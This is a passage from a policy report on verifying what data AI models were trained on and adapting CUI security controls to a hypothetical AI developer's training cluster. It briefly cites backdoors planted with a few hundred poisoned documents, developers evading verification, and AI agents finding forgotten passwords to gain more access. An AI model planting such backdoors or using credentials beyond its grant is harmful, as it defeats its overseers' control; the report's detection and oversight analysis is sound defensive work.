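A developer that did this could show a regulator a valid signature for the approved software while running something else. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats KNOX is meant to stop, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users of such hardware have to trust both its manufacturer and its operating environment. Attestation therefore moves much of the trust from the developer's logs to whoever controls the building. The guarded facilities in the SL5 draft would not solve this, because the developer's own officers would be in charge of them. A neutral host could run the machines instead, or inspectors could seal the racks and install cameras.

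Better chips might eventually help. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss adding a secure processor to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

### Re-running parts of the training

Attestation concerns the machine, but another approach is to check whether the declared data produced the finished model. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlined this approach, drawing on earlier methods for proving who owns a model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) then developed a protocol called proof of training data.

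Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to produce a seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot train on one dataset and later invent another that fits the same run.

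During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights. It then gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints. The verifier recalculates the seed and confirms the starting weights and the order of the data.

The next test relies on a model usually being a little better at predicting text it has just seen than similar text it has not. Choi and colleagues measure this as the average error on held-out text minus the error on the training example. If the errors are 3.2 and 3.0, the example scores 0.2. The score should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trains on that example, then slowly fade. The verifier checks 1 per cent of the data in each segment between checkpoints, and also looks for sudden jumps in the weights.

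Finally, the verifier reruns any suspicious segments of training, and some random ones, each from the preceding checkpoint. The new weights should be close to the developer's, although small differences between runs rule out an exact match.

| Cheating | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one training run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier data after the join |
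| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No jump in the scores for the data supposedly used |
| Claiming to have used data that the developer skipped | Too many examples with low scores, even when only 5 per cent are missing |
| Adding a lot of undeclared data to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, which retraining confirms |
| Adding a little undeclared data to a few segments | Probably nothing |

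The greatest worry with sensitive data is that its use in training could go undetected. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor. At their figure of about 1,150 tokens per document, those documents would make up only 0.003 per cent of the text in Choi and colleagues' main experiment. A few hundred patient records could go undetected just as easily.

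The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so the protocol leaves out an important part of training.

The tests need only about 1.3 per cent of the original computation, but retraining segments adds to that. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and also tested published models with up to one billion. The verifier needs suitable hardware and has to see all the data, so it becomes another organisation that could leak them.

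### Exact replay and proofs that keep the data secret

Retraining can miss small amounts of undeclared data because the verifier has to allow for small differences between honest runs. These differences arise because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) eliminated them by fixing the order of every calculation. Anyone can replay a step of the model's training on a single graphics chip or ordinary processor and get exactly the same result, so even one undeclared document in that step should show up.

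OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 48 chips in about a month. Training was about five times slower than with standard software, or nearly seven times slower with the hashing used in the published run. Replaying all 80,957 steps would be difficult for anyone alone, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. They published the whole dataset to make this possible, which could not be done with medical records. Auditors of a private model could do the same checks inside a secure site. They might not need the developer's hardware, since *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's chips on an ordinary processor.

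Checking only some of the steps leaves a good chance of missing a small violation. If a developer cheats in *k* of *N* steps and the verifier replays *s* steps at random, the chance of choosing at least one bad step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. In a run of 200 steps, checking 10 would find a single bad step 5 per cent of the time, and one of 10 bad steps 41 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single bad step, the verifier would have to check 180.

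Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by first checking steps with unusual measurements. They adapted a seven-billion-parameter model, planted three violations in 100 steps, and sealed the records before choosing which steps to check. Ten steps were chosen for the random audit, and seven passed before it stopped at a false report, where the company had recorded no change to the weights but the replay produced one. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Targeted checks caught the other two violations.

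On a smaller model, they timed audits designed to catch a company that had secretly quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Checking unusual steps first cut the audit time by 49 per cent when there were five bad steps and by 67 per cent when there were ten. When the cheating was five skipped updates, which did not stand out in the measurements, checking in this order increased the time by 38 per cent. The researchers chose the number of checks knowing where the cheating was, which a real auditor would not know.

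A zero-knowledge proof could solve the privacy problem because it lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. But proving every step of training is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image model. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months.

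Liang and colleagues' method solves an easier problem than proving what data a model was trained on. The developer commits to the model's finished weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. An auditor could test a patient's record this way, but the membership inference experiments showed that a good prediction is only weak evidence that the model trained on the record.

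| Prototype | What it checks | Largest model tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential training (Asad and Grunseid) | Performance only, on eight chips in one machine | About 43 billion parameters | 10 to 13 per cent slower |
| OPEN-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | Any training step, exactly | 1.6 billion | About five times slower |
| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | A sample of steps when adapting a model | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for replay alone | Training 13 to 50 per cent slower at 7 billion |
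| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds to prove the main operations |

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. They were particularly doubtful about re-running another country's training, because both sides would have to trust the data centre used for the re-run. They assumed the adversary was a government with large resources, so a domestic regulator checking a company might manage with less demanding methods.

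In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne called all four of their approaches, including securing infrastructure and auditing data, "significantly underdeveloped". They asked for more research on training runs that outsiders can repeat exactly. Three months later, OPEN-1B provided such a run, but only for a small model.

### Undeclared copies and unlawful data

Suppose a hospital licenses 5,000 patient records to a developer, which commits to the dataset, keeps it on attested machines and lets a verifier replay every step of the declared training. All of these checks could pass even if an engineer had copied the records to a laptop on the day they arrived, because none of them covers the laptop.

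The developer could also secretly train a second model on the records. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a similar trick, in which a developer trains a model on private data first and then on the approved dataset. Choi and colleagues' protocol should catch this trick, because the declared run has to start from the random weights that the seed determines. The protocol cannot reveal a separate run that the developer did not declare.

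Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for undeclared runs by accounting for the time of every AI chip. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 700,000 of those hours were used, the remaining 20,000 may be too few for a large secret training run. But a small run would fit in that time, since Xia and colleagues adapted their seven-billion-parameter model in six minutes on one chip. Adapting a model on 5,000 patient records would not take much longer, and copying the records requires no AI chip.

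A developer could also use a secret model to write synthetic text, then declare only that text as training data for the next model, which can pick up what the secret model learned. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to record which model generated each synthetic example. They cite experiments in which one model picked up another's traits from apparently unrelated text when both came from the same original model.

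Prevention may work better than detection if the developer does not have the data yet. The hospital could send the records in encrypted form and release the key only to a chip that attests that it is running approved software. A copy on the engineer's laptop would then be unreadable. This works only if the software never exports the records and nobody physically attacks the chip. It cannot protect data the developer already holds, such as users' conversations or web pages.

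An inspector would need to search for copies of those data by using lists of servers, backups and vendors and by talking to the people who handle the data. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims.

A valid hash does not show that the developer obtained the data lawfully, because a Merkle root can be computed for any collection, including a pirated library. A developer can record the web address and date of each document, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which proposes proofs that connect training to approved data, acknowledges that such records are "only as good as what pipelines expose". A publisher could ask whether the dataset contains the hash of its book, but the hashes would not match if the copy in the dataset differed by even one comma.

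Licensed data are easier to check. The hospital could sign the root of the dataset it supplies and a list of permitted uses, and an inspector could later confirm that the developer had trained on exactly those records. The signature would prove that the hospital had agreed to those uses, but the inspector would still have to ask the hospital whether its patients had agreed to them.

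## Applying the enclave controls to a hypothetical AI training-data store

A hypothetical AI developer keeps three sensitive datasets in one store. The first contains the clinical notes of 200,000 patients, which a hospital group licensed to the company to train a diagnostic model. The second contains 30 million conversations between users and the company's chatbot. The third contains several thousand genetic sequences of viruses that infect people, some from public databases and some from a laboratory that the company paid to produce them.

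Forty engineers work with the data. An outside vendor employs 300 doctors to grade the model's answers against the notes. About 200 AI agents start training jobs, read the results and fix whatever fails. Training runs on 4,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, in 500 machines. None of the data are CUI, but suppose the company agrees to treat them all as a university treats CUI.

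### Drawing the boundary

A university keeps its enclave small by holding the data in one place and letting people view them through virtual desktops. Virtual desktops would work here too, and would keep the laptops of the engineers and the vendor's doctors out of scope.

Keeping the data in one place is much harder. If the company trains on the data across the whole cluster, CMMC's scoping rule covers all 500 machines and the servers that filter the notes beforehand. The job scheduler and the company-wide login system are also partly in scope because they help protect the data.

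The checkpoints take up far more space than the data. At 50 kilobytes per patient, the hospital's notes come to 10 gigabytes. If each checkpoint is a terabyte and the company saves one every hour for 30 days, it will have 720 terabytes of checkpoints, any of which may contain some of the notes. The CUI regulation does not settle whether such files count as controlled, but they would under NIH's rule on data derivatives. If the company applied the enclave controls only to the original notes, engineers could still copy the checkpoints freely.

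The vendor comes into scope if it receives the notes. Defence contractors must still pass the applicable requirements on to their subcontractors despite the July suspension, according to Latham & Watkins' *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DoD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* (2026). The company could avoid most of this by not sending the vendor any notes and having the doctors grade answers on a virtual desktop. The vendor would still hold grading instructions, though, and similar material was at risk in the Mercor breach.

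AI agents can enlarge the boundary without anyone noticing. When an agent reads a patient's note to find out why a job failed, it passes the text to the language model that does its reasoning. If that model runs on the company's ordinary servers, those servers have processed the note and may have kept a copy in their logs.

The company could shrink the enclave by training the diagnostic model on 32 of the 500 machines, with their own network, storage and copy of the model that the agents use. Those machines' 256 accelerators should be plenty for adapting an existing model to 10 gigabytes of notes, and the other 468 machines would be out of scope for the hospital data. This setup would be the closest equivalent to a university enclave. It would not work for the user conversations if the company wants to use them in its main model, which trains on the whole cluster.

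### NIST's guidance for clusters and AI systems

SP 800-171 suits an office better than a training cluster. CASC (2026), a coalition of academic computing centres, told NIH that the standard concentrates on systems found in a "classic office setting", or the cloud equivalent, and that universities have struggled to build large clusters that meet it to the letter. It asked NIH to consider another NIST document, SP 800-234, which adapts federal security controls to high-performance computing.

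NIST published the final version of SP 800-234 in May. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) add guidance to 60 controls in the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of controls, and name AI training as one of the uses. CASC argues that the guidance also applies to SP 800-171, because NIST derived that standard from the same baseline. The argument is reasonable as technical advice, but CMMC assessors still score the 110 requirements in SP 800-171.

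The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) divides a cluster into four zones. Users log in through an access zone, and a scheduler assigns them machines in a computing zone. Files are kept in a data storage zone, which users can reach through the file system but cannot log in to. Only administrators may enter the management zone. This arrangement would suit the invented company because neither engineers nor agents would need an account on the servers that hold the notes.

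Some ordinary security measures are impractical inside a cluster. Guo and colleagues say in the draft that encrypting traffic between machines may not be feasible, and suggest using a private network instead. SP 800-171 allows for this because it accepts physical safeguards in place of encryption for data in transit. The draft requires a second login factor when a user enters the cluster, but not for each later connection under the same identity. Organisations often set no limit on how long users can stay logged in, because an interruption could ruin a job that runs for weeks.

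The draft also calls regular integrity checks on an entire storage system infeasible and limits the integrity control to system software and information, excluding whatever users manage. That may be sensible in a physics laboratory, but at the company it excludes the training data, so the company could meet the control even if someone had altered a few hundred clinical notes. A better rule would be to hash each dataset when it arrives and check each piece again when a job reads it.

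NIST is also writing overlays for AI systems, including one for developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the developers' overlay as a mapping from SP 800-53 to practices for securing model artifacts and managing misuse. This overlay would probably be the most useful for this case, but NIST has not drafted it. In October, the project's web page, under its new name *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI.

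In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to finish the series in 2027. Its examples are a company that predicts equipment failures and another that screens job applicants, and neither resembles a developer with a cluster of 4,000 accelerators. But the outline extends least privilege to AI agents and training pipelines, and recommends giving pipelines their own identities with access only to specific datasets. It also lists consent and provenance, which SP 800-171 leaves out, among the controls that NIST may add.

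### The 14 families

This table sorts the SP 800-171 controls by how well they would work at the hypothetical company. The last column lists decisions the company would make itself unless an outsider had the power to make them.

| Family and number of requirements | Carries over as written | Needs rewriting | Needs an outsider with power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control (22) | Named accounts, least privilege, managed remote access | Access for agents; sessions that last for weeks | Approval of new uses and recipients |
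| Awareness and training (3) | Courses for engineers and the vendor's doctors | Tests and limits for agents, in place of courses | Nothing |
| Audit and accountability (9) | Synchronised clocks, protected logs | Review of hundreds of millions of entries a day | Which events to log and how long to keep them |
| Configuration management (9) | Standard settings, records of changes | Lists of approved software, when agents keep writing new code | Nothing |
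| Identification and authentication (11) | Unique identities, multi-factor login for people | Credentials for agents and long jobs | Nothing |
| Incident response (3) | Response plans and drills | Leaks through a model's answers | A reporting deadline and a right to examine machines |
| Maintenance (6) | Supervised repairs, wiping equipment before it leaves | Nothing | Nothing |
| Media protection (9) | Locked, encrypted and wiped drives | Treating checkpoints as copies of the data | Labels that say who may receive the data |
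| Personnel security (2) | Screening staff, closing leavers' accounts | Jobs that outlast the employee who started them | How thorough the screening must be |
| Physical protection (6) | Locks, entry logs and visitor escorts | Nothing | Nothing |
| Risk assessment (3) | Scanning for software flaws | Scanning one of many identical machines; testing models for leaks | Which risks are acceptable |
| Security assessment (4) | A system security plan, a plan to close gaps | An inventory of datasets, checkpoints and models | An independent check |
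| System and communications protection (16) | Encrypted storage, a boundary that blocks traffic by default | Traffic between accelerators; release of models | Nothing |
| System and information integrity (7) | Patches and security alerts | Virus scans of huge file systems; checks for altered data | Nothing |

Most of the controls that carry over are routine for a well-run technology company. A locked server room works the same way whether its machines model a jet engine or train a chatbot. Physical protection may even be easier for the company than for the hospital. CASC objects that escorting every visitor would disrupt clinics where staff collect research data while treating patients, a problem that a data centre would not have.

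If a job on the clinical notes finishes and the scheduler gives its accelerators to another team, some of the notes may remain in memory. Guo and colleagues therefore tell operators to clear users' data from an accelerator before reassigning it. SP 800-171 already prohibits leaks through shared resources, so an assessor could test whether the data is cleared by running two jobs in succession on the same accelerator and looking for the first job's data.

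### Audit logs at machine scale

Suppose each of the 500 machines opens 20 files a second during training, and each of the 40 engineers opens 50 files a day by hand. A log of every opening would gain 864 million entries a day from the machines and 2,000 from the engineers. An inspector who wants to know whether an engineer read a neighbour's medical notes would have to find those 2,000 entries among the 864 million from the machines.

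The draft HPC overlay reduces log volume by requiring the most detailed logs from the management zone, followed by the access zone, and giving storage and computing lower priority. This makes sense if the main worry is an intruder taking over the cluster, but it is less suitable for finding out who opened the notes, because they are opened in the storage zone. NIST's AI outline recommends monitoring tools that track interactions with every dataset. The company would have difficulty following both documents if it treated each file opening as a separate event.

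It could instead make one entry for each approved training job, recording the hashes of the dataset and the code, the account, the person responsible, the start and finish times, and where the output went. Opening a file outside an approved job would still create an entry for that file. With 300 jobs a day, the jobs and the engineers would produce about 2,300 entries, few enough for a person to review with good search software. The agents might add 100,000 if each opened 500 files, so software would have to sort those first.

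One log entry per job is enough only if the job can read nothing except the dataset it declared. The file system has to enforce this, and an inspector should test it by submitting a job that tries to open a file outside that dataset. The company would also need to send codes from an append-only log to an outsider, so that nobody could rewrite the entries later without being detected.

Cluster machines often have no local disks, so they cannot store log entries if the central log server fails. SP 800-171 requires an alert when logging fails. For the clinical notes, the company should also pause the job until logging resumes. Pausing would waste some expensive computing time, and a manager facing a deadline might decide against it, so an outside owner of the notes has good reason to require the pause in the licence.

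### AI agents as account holders

SP 800-171 already requires organisations to identify the programs that act for authorised users, which includes AI agents. The requirement also covers backup scripts, but a script does the same thing every night, whereas an agent chooses its own steps and may start other agents.

People often share their passwords with AI agents because it is the quickest way to get the agents working. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and digital identity, warns that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. At the invented company, the log might show that an engineer opened 1,200 clinical notes when an agent did. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the user or system that runs it. Credentials should be short-lived and limited in scope, because agents pursuing a broad goal may find forgotten passwords and use them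 to gain more access.

An agent cannot tap a phone to confirm a login, so the company needs a substitute for the second factor. A reasonable one would be an access token that works only with a secret key the agent also holds, because a thief who copied just the token could not use it. But an assessor following the current wording of SP 800-171 might not know how to score this substitute.

Combining data is a harder problem. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why the diagnostic model keeps missing heart failure. The agent starts two others, one to read clinical notes and one to search the chatbot conversations for people describing the same symptoms. Each agent has permission for what it does, but a table combining their results could match a patient to the chatbot account where she discussed her divorce.

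In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how organisations should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. NIST does not have answers yet. NCCoE summarises the comments received on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asks for more. The project will initially cover agents inside an organisation and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later.

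The company could give each task a credential that opens only one dataset and expires after a few hours. Any agent started during the task would get the same access or less, and a task that needed two datasets would require a person's approval. The log would record the agent, the agent that started it and the engineer responsible. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without thinking, so requests would have to be rare. If each of the 200 agents made 10 requests a day, every engineer would get 50.

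Agents also write code, which makes a list of approved programs hard to maintain. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues addresses this by letting AI models run experiments in confined environments, away from the systems that hold protected weights. The company could likewise have its agents develop code on made-up patient records and allow only tested and signed code to read the real ones. The SL5 draft treats a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to it. Background checks, the usual precaution against insiders, have no obvious equivalent for an agent.

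A simpler problem arises when an engineer starts a 30-day training run and resigns on the fifth day. Closing the engineer's account might stop the run, but leaving the account open would repeat the mistake in the alloy enclave, where a former student could still log in. If the job runs under its own identity, the company can close the engineer's account at once and make another engineer responsible for the job.

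### Releasing a trained model

The university template requires a check before anything made from controlled data leaves the enclave. A reviewer can see whether a graph reveals anyone's measurements, but cannot tell this by looking at a file of model weights. Universities have trouble even with ordinary results, and CASC reports that its members are frustrated by the lack of guidance on how far they must summarise data before sharing them.

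The closest thing to a release check in NIST's AI outline is testing for exfiltration, with a frequency that depends on how sensitive the data are. NIST notes that attackers who already know more can extract more, so the company's testers should have parts of real records to use as prompts. NIST also assumes that leaks may matter less during training, when ordinary security can prevent them. The hypothetical company can safely rely on that assumption only if its checkpoints are inside the boundary.

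The release test would have to vary across the three datasets. For the hospital's notes, testers would try to make the model complete real notes, and the company would release the model only with the hospital's agreement. For user conversations, testers would run the same test on a sample, and an auditor would also check that the company had excluded conversations from users who refused permission. This check should happen before training starts because removing one user's conversations from a trained model is difficult.

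A leakage test would miss most of the danger from a model trained on pathogen sequences. Some of the sequences are already public, and the model could help someone design a more dangerous virus without reproducing any sequence from its training data. The company would need biosecurity specialists to test what the model can do. CMMC assessors aren't trained to do this, and SP 800-171 doesn't define a passing result.

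### Who could play the owner's part

Few of the powers that the government has over CUI exist for the invented company's data.

| | CUI at a university | Hospital records | User conversations | Pathogen sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels the data | The agency | The hospital, through the licence | The company | The company, or the laboratory by contract |
| Who pays whom | The agency pays the university | The company pays the hospital | Some users pay the company | The company pays the laboratory; public data are free |
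| Who can inspect | Government assessors | The hospital, if the licence allows it | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely |
| Who can sue or impose penalties | The Justice Department and whistleblowers | The hospital, for breach of contract | Users and consumer-protection authorities | The laboratory, for breach of contract |

The hospital could come closest to filling the agency's role. It could require SP 800-171 in the licence, as NIH does for genomes, and add the rules on agents and checkpoints. It could also demand regular inspections and the right to examine the company's machines after a breach. If the hospital has removed identifying details to the legal standard, US health privacy law generally no longer protects the records, so their protection depends mostly on the contract.

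However, the company pays the hospital, so a hospital that complains may lose income, whereas the Air Force can withhold payment from a university that neglects its enclave. The hospital might also have no one who understands a training cluster. Several hospitals could share an assessor and use the same licence terms, which would give them that expertise and make it harder for the company to switch to a less demanding supplier.

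Individual users have much less power. They can delete their conversations or stop using the chatbot, and they may be able to sue after a leak, but the company will not let every user inspect its servers. A large employer whose staff use the chatbot could negotiate inspection rights, much as a hospital could. For everyone else, a regulator would have to act as the owner. Consumer-protection authorities can already pursue a company that breaks its privacy promises, usually after someone has noticed. To match a CUI agency, the regulator would also need to specify in advance which conversations require stricter protection and be able to examine access logs without waiting for a complaint.

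Pathogen sequences have no natural owner, since the people at risk are the general public. A laboratory could impose terms on the sequences it produced but has little reason to, and nobody could impose terms on sequences already online. That leaves the government to set them. The independent board that Bloomfield and colleagues propose could label new data and restrict access to them, but Congress has not created it. A government customer might set terms sooner, once the Department of Defense writes the rules for Section 1513, but they would bind only the companies that sell to it.

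Without an outside owner, the company would decide what to protect. In the SL5 draft, for example, the developer designates which models need the highest protection. Thiergart and colleagues are uncertain whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough for that level of protection, and ask whether the government needs to be involved.

An outside owner does not guarantee good labels. Contractors have complained to the Pentagon about inconsistent CUI marking, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Cummings reports that EDUCAUSE asked the Pentagon to stop adding CUI requirements to contracts that involve no CUI. A hospital might label its records just as badly, but the company could not quietly relabel them when the restrictions became inconvenient.

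### Whether trust or liability does the work

The government does not seem to trust universities more than companies. Universities that handle CUI for the Department of Defense must meet the same 110 requirements as any other contractor at the same level, and the government pursued Georgia Tech and Penn State under the same law it uses against companies. The July suspension also covered contractors generally. EDUCAUSE's request for protection from lawsuits suggests that universities take the threat seriously.

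The best evidence that trust matters is that NIH accepts institutions' own word about their security. But NIH also controls access to the genomes, and many of the same institutions depend on its grants, so a university that misled it would have a lot to lose. A fairer test would have a university and an AI developer request the same dataset on identical terms, to see whether the owner demanded more from the developer. Without such a test, liability and outside control look like a better explanation than trust, although reputation may still affect whom an owner chooses to deal with.

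Liability does not guarantee compliance either, as the 2022 audit of research contractors showed. But it gives the owner a remedy when a control fails, and it gives the holder a reason to look for failures first.

The company would also need a stronger deterrent than a university engineering department, because it has more to gain from misusing the data, which could improve its chatbot. If adding the clinical notes to its main model in breach of the licence were worth $5 million, and the hospital had a one-in-ten chance of finding out, only damages of more than $50 million would deter a company that cared only about money. If inspections raised the chance to one in two, damages of more than $10 million would be enough. The company is much more likely to sign a contract with the smaller figure, so the hospital should negotiate inspection rights and damages together.

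### When the developer has the better security team

The company may be better at security than most universities, because a large AI developer can pay for specialists whom few campuses could afford. Cummings reports EDUCAUSE's concern that small organisations may lack the expertise to change their suppliers' default settings. Some universities do have security expertise, and staff from the Universities of Florida and Arkansas helped to write the HPC overlay. No published work compares the number or skill of security staff at AI developers and universities.

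Better staff would matter most for the controls that need rewriting. Recording each training job, enforcing limits on which files it can read and issuing short-lived credentials to agents all take substantial engineering. A frontier developer could probably finish this work in months, while a university with a small compliance office might never start it. Universities might end up copying the developers' versions of these controls.

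A security team's skill helps less with the controls that need an outsider. The company's team might know who had opened every clinical note, but the hospital would still have only the company's word for it. The team also works for the managers who decide what to train on. If those managers told it to give the main model access to the notes, it could do so securely and log every job. An inspector at such a company should spend less time than at a typical university looking for forgotten accounts, and more time comparing the approved jobs with what the hospital agreed to.
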